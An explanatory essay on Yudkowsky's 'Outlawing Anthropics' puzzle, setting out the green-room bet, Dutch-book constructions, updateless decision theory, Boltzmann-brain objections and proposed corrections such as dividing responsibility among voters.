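# "Outlawing Anthropics": Yudkowsky's puzzle about betting on anthropic evidence

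## The green-room bet and why the two calculations disagree

"Outlawing Anthropics" is a thought experiment in decision theory. An agent wakes up as many copies of itself, and the question is whether each copy should treat the colour of its room as evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on decision theory and artificial intelligence, posted it on the discussion forum LessWrong on 8 September 2009, according to an archive listing at GreaterWrong (2009), a mirror of the forum. In the puzzle, an agent that updates on its evidence in what looks like the standard way accepts a bet that, beforehand, it wants its copies to refuse. Its goals and its knowledge of the rules stay the same throughout.

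The puzzle concerns anthropic reasoning, which is reasoning from the fact that one exists or is a particular observer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002) gives a simple example. The evolution of intelligent life on Earth does not show that it evolves on most similar planets, because observers will find themselves on a planet where it evolved, however rare those planets are. An agent's credence in a claim is the probability it assigns to that claim. An agent makes an anthropic update when it changes a credence because it exists or because it finds itself to be a particular observer. Yudkowsky asked whether a rational agent should make such updates.

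### The coin and the rooms

The experiment starts with a logical coin, meaning a fact that mathematics fixes but the agent does not know. Yudkowsky's example is the 256th binary digit of pi, where 1 counts as heads and 0 as tails. The agent goes to sleep and twenty copies of it wake up. If the coin is heads, eighteen copies wake in green rooms and two in red rooms, and if it is tails, these numbers are reversed. The agent knows the setup in advance but not the digit, so it gives heads and tails a 50% probability each.

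Yudkowsky specified a non-quantum coin, such as a digit of pi. On the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, both results of a quantum toss would happen in separate branches, and across them there would certainly be twenty copies in green rooms and twenty in red. A digit of pi has one value, so only one of the two arrangements is real.

Now a copy wakes up and sees green. Yudkowsky thought there were two tenable answers to how confident it should be in heads: 90% and 50%. The first comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

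P(heads | green) = (0.5 × 18/20) / (0.5 × 18/20 + 0.5 × 2/20) = 0.45 / 0.50 = 90%

The fraction 18/20 rests on the anthropic assumption that a copy which knew the coin had landed heads, but had not yet opened its eyes, should be 90% confident of seeing green, as though it were a random pick from the twenty. Bostrom defends this kind of step with a case he calls Dungeon. A hundred prisoners sit in a hundred cells, ninety painted blue on the outside and ten painted red, and each prisoner has to guess the colour of their own cell. Bostrom argues that each should be 90% confident of blue, even if nobody assigned the cells by lottery. He defends this partly by considering bets. If all the prisoners share one credence, 90% is the only value at which nobody can set up bets that are sure to lose the group money. Yudkowsky later used bets to argue in the opposite direction.

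The case for 50% is that some copy would wake in a green room whether the coin landed heads or tails. Seeing green therefore rules out neither outcome, so on this view a copy that sees it has no reason to change its original estimate.

Two general rules, both named by Bostrom, dominate discussion of anthropic updates. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), an agent reasons as if drawn at random from the actual observers in its reference class, the set of observers it counts itself among. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), an agent treats its own existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers who could be that agent. The rules give different answers when the hypotheses differ in how many observers there are. In Bostrom's Incubator case, a machine creates one person if a fair coin lands tails and two people if it lands heads. A person who wakes in the dark should give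 tails a credence of 1/2 by SSA alone, but 1/3 if they also accept SIA.

SIA and SSA agree in Yudkowsky's puzzle because there are twenty copies either way. The formulas in DiGiovanni (2024), *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, show why. SIA compares the number of observers who have the experience in question under each hypothesis, here 18 and 2. SSA, with all twenty copies in the reference class, compares the proportions, 18/20 and 2/20. Both ratios are nine to one, so both rules update an even prior to 90%.

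The match depends on putting all twenty copies in the reference class. DiGiovanni also describes a version of SSA with the narrowest possible class, containing only observers who have exactly the same experience. Every member of that class sees green whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the ratio is one to one and the credence stays at 50%. This narrow class is an exception to Bostrom's observation that the choice of reference class often seems irrelevant when the number of observers is fixed.

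### The bet

The experimenter now asks every copy in a green room whether each green-room copy should receive $1 and each red-room copy should lose $3. If they all say yes, the experimenter makes these payments and deductions. Yudkowsky stipulates that each dollar is worth one unit of utility, so the answer doesn't depend on a dislike of risk or on money being worth less to the rich.

| | Heads | Tails |
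|---|---|---|
| Green-room copies | 18 × $1 = $18 | 2 × $1 = $2 |
| Red-room copies | 2 × −$3 = −$6 | 18 × −$3 = −$54 |
| Total | +$12 | −$52 |

In the green-room calculation, a copy that has updated to 90% credence in heads works out the expected total as 0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = +$5.60, and says yes. In the advance calculation, made before the experiment, the agent instead evaluates a policy, a rule that fixes what to do for each thing it might observe. The policy "say yes if you wake in a green room" has an expected value of 0.5 × $12 − 0.5 × $52 = −$20, so the agent wants its copies to say no. Both calculations use the same totals for heads and tails but different probabilities. The bet is worth taking at any credence in heads above 81.25%, and the update raises the agent's credence from 50% to 90%.

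Updating does not usually conflict with planning in advance. Suppose the experimenter picked one of the twenty copies at random and let that copy decide for everyone, but only if its room was green. The chosen copy would get to decide nine times in ten on heads and one time in ten on tails. The policy of saying yes would then have an advance value of 0.5 × 0.9 × $12 − 0.5 × 0.1 × $52 = +$2.80. This is half of the $5.60 calculated after updating, because half the time the chosen copy is in a red room and there is no bet, so planning and updating agree. In Yudkowsky's version, the experimenter asks all the green-room copies, and there are always at least two. If their policy is to say yes, the bet always goes ahead, whether the coin lands heads or tails. The $52 loss therefore has a 50% chance of happening when assessed before the experiment, but each green-room copy puts the chance at 10%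 when deciding whether to risk it.

The comparison is fair only if the agent wants the same thing at both times, so Yudkowsky assumes that the copies care about one another. A selfish copy in a green room would ignore the totals, since it gains its dollar whether the coin lands heads or tails, and its disagreement with the earlier agent would be a conflict of interest. Yudkowsky also gives a reason to expect the assumption to hold. An agent that cares about its own future but not about its copies would, if it could, change itself so that its future copies cared about each other, because it expects to be one of them and would do better on average.

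No copy can bring about the bet alone, so the answer also depends on how the agent treats choices that resemble its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines an option's value by what the act causes, excluding merely evidential links. A causal decision theorist in a green room therefore holds the other copies' answers fixed. Evidential decision theory, as defined in Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, makes the choice depend on the evidential connections between an option and its possible outcomes. The copies are in the same situation and think in the same way, so a copy that learned it had said yes would expect the others to say yes too. It can therefore count the full +$5.60 as the value of its own "yes". Yudkowsky's own timeless decision theory also gives +$5.60, because the agent decides as if it were setting the output of every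 instance of its computation.

For causal agents, Yudkowsky suggests adding a penalty, such as everyone losing $50 if the green-room copies give conflicting answers. Each copy then has a strong reason to give the answer it expects from the others, but the group could still agree on either yes or no. Yudkowsky replies that causal agents should be able to coordinate on yes in a simpler game, where they each get $10 if all say yes, lose $5 if all say no and lose $50 if they split. If they can do that, they can also settle on yes in the green rooms. The penalty is only there to help the copies coordinate and isn't included in the calculation of either the +$5.60 or the −$20.

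Yudkowsky first suspected that the puzzle rested on a kind of double counting. A green-room copy thinks heads likely because heads means many green-room copies, and it then also counts the dollars going to all those copies. To test this, he restated the bet for a paperclip maximiser, an agent that values only the number of paperclips in existence. If all the green-room copies say yes, the experimenter creates one paperclip on heads or destroys three on tails. If their answers conflict, the experimenter destroys five.

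The payoff no longer grows with the number of copies, and no copy cares about its own welfare or anyone else's. The two calculations still disagree, because the bet is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6 paperclips in a green room and 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 in advance. So the disagreement does not come from adding up benefits to a varying number of friends, or from a tension between selfishness and altruism. Many copies still answer one question with a single joint outcome, and much of the later argument is about that feature.

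### From a bad bet to a sure loss

Yudkowsky called the result a dynamic inconsistency because the agent prefers one action in advance and another when the time comes, even though its goals have not changed. The green-room bet does not by itself show that such an agent is exploitable. The bet looks bad in advance, but it can still pay off, since the copies win $12 between them if the coin landed heads.

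The stricter charge is that the agent is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent would accept as each is offered but that together lose money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that if the bets are offered at different times, the bookmaker must have a procedure, available at the outset, that guarantees the profit. Yudkowsky's post does not contain a Dutch book, but adding one side bet creates one. Suppose that before the experiment a bookmaker offers the agent a bet that loses $13 on heads and wins $51 on tails, to be settled from the copies' shared funds.

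| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Side bet, taken in advance | −$13 | +$51 |
| Green-room bet | +$12 | −$52 |
| Total | −$1 | −$1 |

When the agent assigns a 50% probability to heads, the side bet has an expected value of +$19, so the agent takes it. Later, the copies in green rooms take the green-room bet, which they calculate has an expected value of +$5.60. Together, the two bets lose $1 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

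Remembering the side bet does not help the copies. A copy in a green room puts the chance of heads at 90%, so it values the side bet alone at 0.9 × −$13 + 0.1 × $51 = −$6.60. Saying yes to the second bet replaces that expected loss with a certain loss of $1, which looks like an improvement. An agent that knows in advance that its copies will say yes still wants the side bet, because it expects to lose $20 without it and exactly $1 with it. It avoids the loss only if it can make sure beforehand that its copies will refuse.

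A Dutch book is unimpressive if the bookmaker has inside knowledge, since someone who already knew the digit of pi could take money from anybody. Armendt, in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, therefore describes a cunning bettor who knows the agent's odds but has no information about the world that the agent lacks. The side bet meets this condition because the bookmaker offers it whatever the digit is. The green-room bet needs more care, because a bookmaker who visited all twenty rooms could count the green ones and work out how the coin had landed. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, deals with the same difficulty by using several bookmakers with a joint account. Here there could be one in each room, offering the bet if the walls are green and comparing notes only after the copies have answered. Each bookmaker knows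 what the copy in that room knows, and the copy learns nothing new from the offer.

Conitzer's paper contains a Dutch book much like this one. In one version, two like-minded agents share an account. There is a 50% chance that both will wake and a 25% chance for each that it will wake alone. In advance they take a bet that wins 22 if only one wakes and loses 20 if both do. Each agent that wakes is then offered a bet that loses 24 if it is alone and wins 9 if the other is awake too. On waking, an agent's credence that both are awake is 2/3. If it also assumes that the other will choose as it does, it values accepting at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = +4. The pair then lose 2 overall, whether one agent wakes or both do.

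Conitzer is more cautious about sure losses spread over several agents than about those that fall on one. Rational players with different preferences can bring about a result that is worse for all of them, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. But the two agents in this example want the same thing, as Yudkowsky's copies do, which makes the loss harder to excuse. Conitzer blames evidential decision theory and does not fault the credence of 2/3, whereas Yudkowsky blamed the update.

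Yudkowsky's argument relies on self-modification. Before the experiment, the agent expects to be $20 better off if its copies refuse the green-room bet, so if it can rewrite its own way of deciding, it has a reason to do so. One rewrite that works is to have the copies keep their credence in heads at 50% after they see green. They would then repeat the advance calculation in the green room and refuse. Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively consistent if it would not choose to change its own way of deciding, and he considers the lack of this property a serious flaw in a decision system. He inferred that agents, whether they start out selfish or care only about paperclips, will not want their future versions to update on anthropic evidence. He was uneasy about where this led, because an agent that gave up anthropic reasoning might have no way to deny that it was a Boltzmann brain, a momentary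 mind produced by random fluctuations.

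## The case for not updating

A decision theory without anthropic updates already existed when Yudkowsky suggested that agents should stop making them. Wei Dai had described it on LessWrong in August 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, and readers came to call it updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai then applied it to anthropic problems in *Torture vs Dust vs the Presumptuous Philosopher* (2009), a few days before the green-room puzzle appeared. Yudkowsky presented *Forcing Anthropics* (7 September 2009) as a follow-up to Dai's post, and he subtitled the next day's puzzle "An Updateless Dilemma".

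Anthropic puzzles had led Dai to UDT. His *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012) starts with Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about a sleeper who wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss. It then moves to indexical uncertainty, or uncertainty about who, where or when one is, and ends with Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, the standard problems in decision theory. In the comments, Dai adds that the first post he links to dates from 1997, when he had no interest in AI and was wondering how people would deal with probabilities once minds could be copied.

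Before he arrived at UDT, Dai had also begun to doubt that expected utility theory could handle such cases. *Indexical Uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* concerns an axiom the theory depends on, that someone who prefers A to B must also prefer a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C. The axiom makes sense when the uncertainty is about the state of the world, since only one of the two results will happen. But twenty copies in twenty rooms all exist together, and Dai suspected that the axiom might fail there because what happens to one copy may affect how much the agent cares about what happens to another.

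### How UDT handles the bet

Dai models the agent as a computer program, S, with access to its own source code. Its input X is a string containing all its memories and sensory data, and its decision is an output string Y. The world is also a program, which contains S as a subroutine. If the world calls S on input X in several places, S returns the same Y in all of them, so the agent's choice of Y determines what happens in each place. It also determines the output of any other program that is logically equivalent to S.

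The agent may not know which program its world is, so it has a list of candidates, P1, P2, P3 and so on, and a utility function U over the ways in which they could run. For each possible output Y, it forms a probability distribution P_Y over their execution histories E1, E2, E3 and so on, supposing that S returns Y on input X. It then returns the output with the highest value of

Σ P_Y(E1, E2, E3, …) × U(E1, E2, E3, …)

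where the sum runs over all the combinations of histories. If what the agent wants in one world doesn't depend on what happens in another, it can simply give each world program a prior probability and take an ordinary expected value.

This procedure does not use Bayes' rule. If the input shows that some candidate worlds never call S on X and don't otherwise depend on its output, the agent can ignore those worlds, but it does not set their probabilities to zero and scale up the rest.

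The agent can still learn. In one of Dai's examples, it must state the probability that the next ball from an urn will be red, under a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities. The urn starts with five red balls and five white ones. S takes the draws so far as its input, and its best output is the share of red among the remaining balls, which is 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. Bayes' rule gives the same numbers. Yudkowsky has since described an updateless agent's learning as reacting to new information the way its past self would have wanted.

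The green-room bet needs two world programs, each with a prior probability of 50%.

| | Heads program | Tails program |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to S("green") | 18 | 2 |
| Calls to S("red") | 2 | 18 |
| Total if S("green") is "yes" | +$12 | −$52 |
| Total if S("green") is "no" | $0 | $0 |

S outputs "no", because "yes" is worth −$20, as in the advance calculation, and "no" is worth nothing. U scores each run of the world once, with all the payments included, so the number of calls to S (eighteen on heads, two on tails) does not weight the outcomes. The agent never has to assign a probability to heads after seeing green, so it doesn't have to choose between 50% and 90%.

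An agent with enough computing power would know the digit of pi that serves as the logical coin. Dai gives his agent a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which supplies probabilities for mathematical facts that the agent hasn't worked out. The expected value of −$20 assumes that this subroutine assigns 50% to each outcome of the coin. Dai wrote that how the subroutine should work was an open problem.

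### Hanson's objection

In a comment on the puzzle, the economist Robin Hanson objected that game theory has many ordinary examples of time-inconsistent choices, and that it was a huge leap to blame anthropic updating until someone had tried the usual ways of resolving them here. Dai replied that he and others blamed Bayesian updating in general, and that anthropic reasoning was just one application of a theory that did without updating.

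A puzzle called counterfactual mugging is a more extreme case of not updating. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. There are no copies to count, and once the agent has seen heads, paying gets it nothing. In Dai's version the agent starts with $100. If Omega never errs, an agent that would pay ends up with an average of 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050, and one that would refuse keeps its $100. A UDT agent therefore pays, even though it has seen the coin land heads. In the green-room bet, by contrast, a copy that sees green has not ruled out tails, so it can refuse the bet without making a sacrifice for a world it knows isn't real.

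Hanson was not satisfied. Dai had said that UDT seemed to solve every case of time inconsistency with one agent, but the usual cases in game theory involve several. Suppose A decides whether to cheat B, and B then decides whether to punish A, which would also harm B. B would like to commit to punishing A, but once A has cheated, B would rather not do it. Dai attributed this to updating as well. If A can predict B, then B should treat its decision as affecting whether A cheats, even after A has cheated. But A can reason the same way and cheat, expecting B to foresee this and see no point in punishing. Dai acknowledged that UDT removed the inconsistency but created another problem, because it in effect turned games with successive moves into games with simultaneous moves, which have more equilibria. The green-room copies avoid this problem because they run the same program and want the same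 thing.

Yudkowsky agreed that UDT handled the bet. He wrote in the same discussion that the anthropic problem had remained for his own timeless decision theory (TDT), which still conditions on seeing green, but not for UDT. But he had not adopted UDT, partly because it couldn't be read as advice about what to believe, which left the anthropic questions open.

### Boltzmann brains

Some people believe that a copy in a green room should stay at 50%, and a later LessWrong post, *Outlawing Anthropics: Dissolving the Dilemma*, defends that answer. Yudkowsky instead argues against updating on the grounds that it leads to bad results in betting. DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* treats these two objections separately. DiGiovanni has some sympathy for the view that the update makes no sense as a response to evidence, but does not accept that poor results under a particular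 decision theory count against it.

Yudkowsky had argued against the 50% answer the day before he posted the bet. In *Forcing Anthropics*, a digit of pi determines whether a billion copies of you wake in green rooms and one in a red room, or the reverse. You wake in a red room. If you stay at 50% because someone was going to see red either way, he asks, why don't you believe you are a Boltzmann brain?

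The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann suggested that our orderly region of the universe might be a chance fluctuation in a much larger disordered one. Small fluctuations are far more common than large ones, so on this account a brain that lasts for a single thought is far more likely to form than a whole region of galaxies. Most of these brains would experience something like television static, but a very few would have experiences as orderly as reading this sentence.

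Someone who stays at 50% in the red room can't argue against a random universe by saying that orderly experience would be extraordinarily rare there but normal if some law had made the universe start out orderly. By the same reasoning that keeps them at 50%, a big enough random universe was bound to contain this experience somewhere, and Yudkowsky thinks it is also the simpler hypothesis. Successful predictions don't help either, because some brain was bound to see every one of them come true. He grants that the position isn't quite a contradiction, but he was not willing to accept it because it means giving up science and induction.

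Several readers replied that the Boltzmann brain hypothesis has no bearing on what to do. They argued that an agent should decide for the cases in which its choices matter, and a Boltzmann brain cannot benefit from being rational because it disappears before its choices have any effect. Dai wrote that an agent using updateless decision theory cannot meaningfully say that it is or isn't a Boltzmann brain, because it is always both. At most, it can say that most of the value it can create lies near non-Boltzmann brains.

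A choice with an immediate benefit is more awkward. One commenter imagined spending the next hour either lifting weights or eating chocolate. The benefit of lifting weights comes later, while chocolate is enjoyable right away, so anyone who expects to dissolve when the hour is up should eat the chocolate. A UDT agent can still choose the weights, because its decision also governs people who will survive the hour, and it may care much more about them. The theory does not specify how much more it should care.

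Yudkowsky had asked about belief. One reader of *Forcing Anthropics* said that they still did not expect to dissolve without warning, whether or not there was anything useful to do about it, and that the coherence of their experience called for an explanation.

Some of the other replies do concern belief. In one, a reader argued that a random universe only looks like a simple hypothesis. "My experiences come from a random generator" is short, but to account for those experiences, the hypothesis must also specify which of the generator's outputs they are, and rarer outputs take longer to specify. With this included, the hypothesis is too complex to take seriously. The reader then asked whether this argument was anthropic reasoning after all.

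Suppose the twenty copies in the green-room puzzle are numbered, and a complete hypothesis must specify both the coin's result and which copy one is. The forty possible hypotheses are about equally complex. A copy that sees green can rule out all but twenty of them, and the coin landed heads in eighteen of those, which seems to bring back the 90%.

Another reply is that the hypothesis that one is a Boltzmann brain undermines itself. A Boltzmann brain's memories are accidents, so an agent that took itself for one would have no reason to trust the physics that led it to that conclusion. This reply doesn't involve counting observers, so someone who stays at 50% can use it. But it may not settle the matter, because Pittard, in *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge*, disputes the common assumption that evidence for vast numbers of Boltzmann brains is worrying only if it makes it reasonably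 likely that one is a Boltzmann brain. If Pittard is right, the problem remains even for someone who refuses to regard themselves as a random pick from the observers.

Yudkowsky has continued to use the anthropic argument. *Boltzmann brains, like Doomsday, require no explaining* criticizes a newer post of his, in which he calls orderly experience "overwhelming anthropic evidence" against any physics that makes most brains Boltzmann brains. The objection is that this treats each observer as a random draw from all observers. One defender says the argument needs no such draw, because the Boltzmann theory predicts that your experience will dissolve into chaos within fifteen seconds, and it doesn't. But the theory also implies that a few brains will get through the fifteen seconds intact, so to count the result against the theory, one still has to take into account how rare those brains are.

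### Turning probabilities into values

UDT can do without the disputed probabilities because the agent's values account for some of the effect those probabilities would have on its decisions. Dai showed this with the Presumptuous Philosopher, a thought experiment that Bostrom had used against SIA, the rule that favours hypotheses with more observers. Physicists have narrowed their search to two equally plausible theories. T1 implies a trillion trillion observers, and T2 implies a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them, but a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary because T2 is already about a trillion times more likely.

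Dai turned this into a decision. The experiment costs a dollar. Without it, people will assume T2 and build a power plant that, if T1 is true, will blow up and kill someone. A UDT agent keeps the theories at 50% each, but its program runs about a trillion times as often in a T2 world. Skipping the experiment would therefore save a dollar about a trillion times in a T2 world for each person it killed in a T1 world. An agent that adds up costs and benefits, and values a life at less than a trillion dollars, will skip the experiment, as the philosopher says to, without thinking T2 more likely than T1. An agent that thinks no number of saved dollars can make up for a death will run it. Dai compared this to an earlier puzzle of Yudkowsky's, about whether specks of dust in enough people's eyes could be worse than the torture of one person.

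Dai concluded that, in general, UDT "converts anthropic reasoning problems into ethical problems". Someone with firm views about probability could adjust their morality to match, or do the reverse if their moral views were firmer, and Dai had tried both. He also allowed that anthropic reasoning and ethics perhaps shouldn't be linked so closely, in which case the whole approach was misguided.

The green-room bet avoids most of this because Yudkowsky fixed the values in advance. There are twenty copies whether the coin lands heads or tails, so an agent refuses the bet whether it cares about their average wealth or their total wealth, because it expects to lose $1 per copy.

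Critics complained that UDT had only moved the problem. One participant on LessWrong called it a bare definition of reflective consistency and "a non-solution". Under UDT, an agent thinks exactly as its original self would, which guarantees that the original self won't be disappointed. This critic preferred TDT, which is not reflectively consistent in general but gives correct answers over a fairly large domain. A commenter on Dai's post similarly objected that UDT left the problem to unspecified "preference". Dai answered that the connection could still be informative, because a strong argument for or against SIA would have implications for what a person should prefer.

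For the green-room bet, the charge that UDT restates the problem is partly fair. Its calculation is the same as the one made in advance, and the formula gives no reason why a copy should still follow it after seeing green. But Dai does show how a copy could follow it without ignoring what it has seen, since the colour of the room still determines which output it has to choose.

Someone who went through many copying experiments would see green rooms with some frequency. For this reason, one commenter could not accept that anthropic questions had no definite answers and came down to ethical intuitions. UDT only ranks outputs, so it does not predict how often a copy should expect to see a green room.

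Dai has since become less confident, writing in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) that he is not sure UDT is even on the right track. It seems to him that treating the different approaches to anthropic reasoning as different preferences sidesteps the problem, and he asks where those preferences are supposed to come from. UDT also assumes that the agent has no indexical values, such as caring about itself more than about an identical copy, but humans seem to have them. And a UDT agent can work out which other decisions are correlated with its own by examining its source code, which humans cannot do.

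One researcher replied that committing in advance to caring about one's copies always makes sense, and that failing to do so is therefore irrational. Yudkowsky had said something similar about selfish agents in 2009. Dai still considered most of the problems on his list wide open.

### Whether the earlier self should have the last word

Yudkowsky judges the copies by what the agent wanted before the experiment. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni questions whether an earlier self has the authority to set that standard. DiGiovanni draws on Hedden's time-slice rationality, which treats a person now and the same person later as different decision-makers. They mostly share values but have different evidence, and neither's point of view is privileged. On this view, the later self has to consider the earlier one only as it would any other agent it might need to coordinate with.

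On this view, the agent in Yudkowsky's puzzle should bind its copies to refuse the bet if it can. An unbound copy should decide using what it knows in the green room. If the side bet and the green-room bet then lose a dollar between them, the loss results from two decisions by two decision-makers, neither of whom could fully control the outcome.

DiGiovanni accepts that it may be reasonable to persuade oneself beforehand to be updateless, so the two sides can agree that Yudkowsky's agent would rewrite itself if it could. Yudkowsky thinks this reveals a flaw in how the agent decides, while DiGiovanni thinks it shows only what the earlier self would like the later one to do. A defender of UDT can point out that the agent and its copies have the same goals, and copies who refuse will do $20 better on average. But that average gives heads and tails equal weight, as the agent did before the experiment,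 and a copy that has updated no longer considers them equally likely.

The disagreement matters most when there was no earlier self to make a plan. Yudkowsky's agent knows the rules before it goes to sleep, so it can plan for its copies. But nobody existed before the universe began who could have made a plan about Boltzmann brains. DiGiovanni objects that people have used updatelessness and sure losses to support anthropic views even in such cases.

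That would leave room for an agent that refuses the green-room bet and still treats its orderly experience as evidence about physics. DiGiovanni suggested something similar in the comments on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. A commenter had argued that agents will often have reason to make their future selves updateless, so most decision-makers in the universe would descend from agents that had done so, and it would then be odd if anthropic updating were correct. DiGiovanni replied that an agent can become updateless from its present prior onwards and keep the updates it has already made.

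## The case for updating and correcting the decision

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, a reader called Psy-Kosh asked how the puzzle was anthropic and described a version without copying. Twenty ordinary people meet and agree on a strategy. The experimenter uses a logical coin to choose between a bucket with 18 green marbles and 2 red ones and a bucket with 2 green and 18 red. Each person then draws a marble from the chosen bucket without looking and keeps it. They can't see each other's marbles or talk. Everyone with a green marble votes on the same bet as before, with marbles in place of rooms.

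A person who draws green should be 90% confident that the bucket is the mostly green one. This is an ordinary inference from a random draw, and it needs no assumption about which observer one is likely to be. Over 100 rounds, a given player would draw green about 50 times, and the bucket would be mostly green in about 45 of those rounds. But this still conflicts with the players' earlier calculation. They agree beforehand to refuse the bet because its expected value is −$20, and then everyone who draws green calculates an expected value of +$5.60.

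Yudkowsky argued that agents should give up anthropic updates because they lead to this conflict. If an everyday update leads to it too, the same argument counts against updating on the color of a marble. Psy-Kosh concluded that if the puzzle was an argument against updating at all, it was an argument against Bayesian updating in general, at least under logical uncertainty. Another reader thought the logical coin was irrelevant, and the numbers are the same with an ordinary coin. Dai was willing to give up updating in all cases. Anyone unwilling to do that has a reason to keep the 90% probability and look for a mistake in how the holder of a green marble uses it.

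Yudkowsky at first thought Psy-Kosh meant that only one person would draw a marble, which would have removed the paradox. After Psy-Kosh explained that everyone draws and everyone with a green marble votes, Yudkowsky agreed that the problems looked equivalent. He called it an extremely good point, especially because someone with a green marble should indeed be at 90%. He then added a note to his post saying that Psy-Kosh had converted the puzzle into a non-anthropic problem.

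### Ten people and one or nine deciders

Another LessWrong user, cousin_it, later restated the problem in a simpler form. Ten people who want to help children in Africa go into separate rooms, and the experimenter tosses a coin. If it lands heads, one of them, chosen at random, becomes a "decider". If it lands tails, nine do. Each person learns whether they are a decider, but not how many other deciders there are. The deciders then say "yea" or "nay", and the experimenter gives money to a charity according to their answers.

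| | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) |
|---|---|---|
| All say "yea" | $100 | $1,000 |
| All say "nay" | $700 | $700 |
| They disagree | cannot happen | $0 |

If the ten plan in advance to say "yea", the expected donation is 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $100 = $550. "Nay" gives $700 for certain, so they should plan to say "nay". But a person who learns that they are a decider has evidence for tails, which raises their credence in it to 90%. The expected donation from "yea" is now 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, which is more than the $700 from "nay".

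cousin_it insisted that only one answer could be right, and gave no credit for saying that UDT or reflective consistency requires "nay". Whoever said so also had to find the error in the $910. One reader doubted that this was a fair demand, and compared it to asking for the error in refusing to pay in counterfactual mugging, where the trouble lies in the decision theory and not in a particular step of the sum. The comparison isn't exact. The person who refuses Omega already knows how the coin landed, while a decider still has to allow for both outcomes and so needs to weigh them correctly.

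### What the sum leaves out

One commenter laid the marble game out as a grid, with a column for each round and a row for each player. Suppose that everyone with a green marble always says yes. One player, Alice, draws green in about 50 of every 100 rounds. In those rounds the group wins 45 × $12 and loses 5 × $52, a gain of $280, or $5.60 a round. In the 50 rounds in which she draws red, it wins 5 × $12 and loses 45 × $52, a loss of $2,280. Over all 100 rounds the group loses $2,000, or $20 a round.

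So $5.60 is the right average for the rounds in which Alice votes, but it excludes the rounds in which the others follow the same policy and she has no vote. Each of the twenty players could find that the bet had made money over their own green rounds, although the group had lost heavily overall. This can happen because eighteen players see green in a profitable round and only two do in a losing one.

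In conversation with Yudkowsky, Bostrom proposed a way to offset this. In the paperclip version of the puzzle, a copy in a green room would reason that on heads it is 1/18 responsible for the new paperclip, because eighteen copies said yes, while on tails it is 1/2 responsible for destroying three. The value of saying yes is then 0.9 × 1/18 − 0.1 × 3/2 = −0.1 paperclips, so the copy refuses. A commenter applied the same method to the decider problem. With nine deciders on tails and one on heads, "yea" is worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110 and "nay" is worth 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140.

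The match with the advance calculation is no accident. Write P(h) for the prior probability of an outcome h, n(h) for the number of people who vote if h is the case, and V(h) for the total payoff. A voter's updated credence in h is P(h) × n(h) / N, where N is the number of voters expected in advance. Multiplying this by a share of the payoff, V(h) / n(h), cancels n(h) and leaves

Σ P(h) × V(h) / N

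which is the advance value divided by N. There are 10 expected voters in the marble game and 5 in the decider problem, so −1 paperclip becomes −0.1, and $550 and $700 become $110 and $140. Division by a constant never changes which option is better.

A different proposal keeps the full payoffs and changes the odds. Suppose the experimenter picks one of the people with green marbles at random and uses that person's answer for everyone. This doesn't change the result if they would all have given the same answer. But being picked is evidence, because a given green-marble holder has a 1/18 chance of being picked if the bucket is mostly green and a 1/2 chance if it is mostly red. Drawing green had moved the odds to 9:1 in favor of the mostly green bucket. Being picked multiplies them by (1/18)/(1/2), or 1/9, returning them to 1:1, and at those odds the bet is worth −$20. Picking from all twenty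 people, as in the earlier variant where planning and updating agreed, would leave the odds at 9:1.

Other readers treated the group as the decision-maker. Alice learns that she drew a green marble, but the group learns only that somebody did. That was certain from the start, so the group's credence stays at 50%. A commenter illustrated this with two people and two marbles. One marble is green, and the other is green if the coin lands heads and red if it lands tails. Someone who draws green should put the chance of heads at 2/3, but a plan for how green-marble holders should vote should use 1/2, because there will be a green marble either way. Psy-Kosh answered that 2/3 was still the right credence for the person holding the marble, and that a peculiar payment rule could change what that person should do but not what they should believe. The two then suspected that they agreed and were only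 describing the problem differently.

| | Green-marble bet | Decider problem, "yea" against "nay" |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | +$5.60 | $910 against $700 |
| Responsibility divided | −$2 | $110 against $140 |
| One voter picked at random | −$20 | $550 against $700 |
| Group as decider | −$20 | $550 against $700 |

All of these corrections remove the same factor. The update gives an outcome more weight the more people vote in it, which is correct for estimating where a given voter is likely to be. But the uncorrected sum then credits each voter with the whole of a result that happens only once. Yudkowsky dropped his suspicion of double counting when the puzzle remained after he changed the payoffs to paperclips, but eighteen voters can still each count the same paperclip as the result of their own vote.

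### Testing the corrections

Yudkowsky's first reaction to dividing responsibility was "Ewwww", though he wasn't comfortable with concluding that he was a Boltzmann brain either. He did not explain the distaste, but one plausible reason is that a paperclip maximiser wants more paperclips to exist and doesn't care who gets the credit. If the coin landed heads and all the copies say yes, one whole paperclip is created, and it is odd for an agent that cares only about paperclips to count it as 1/18 of one.

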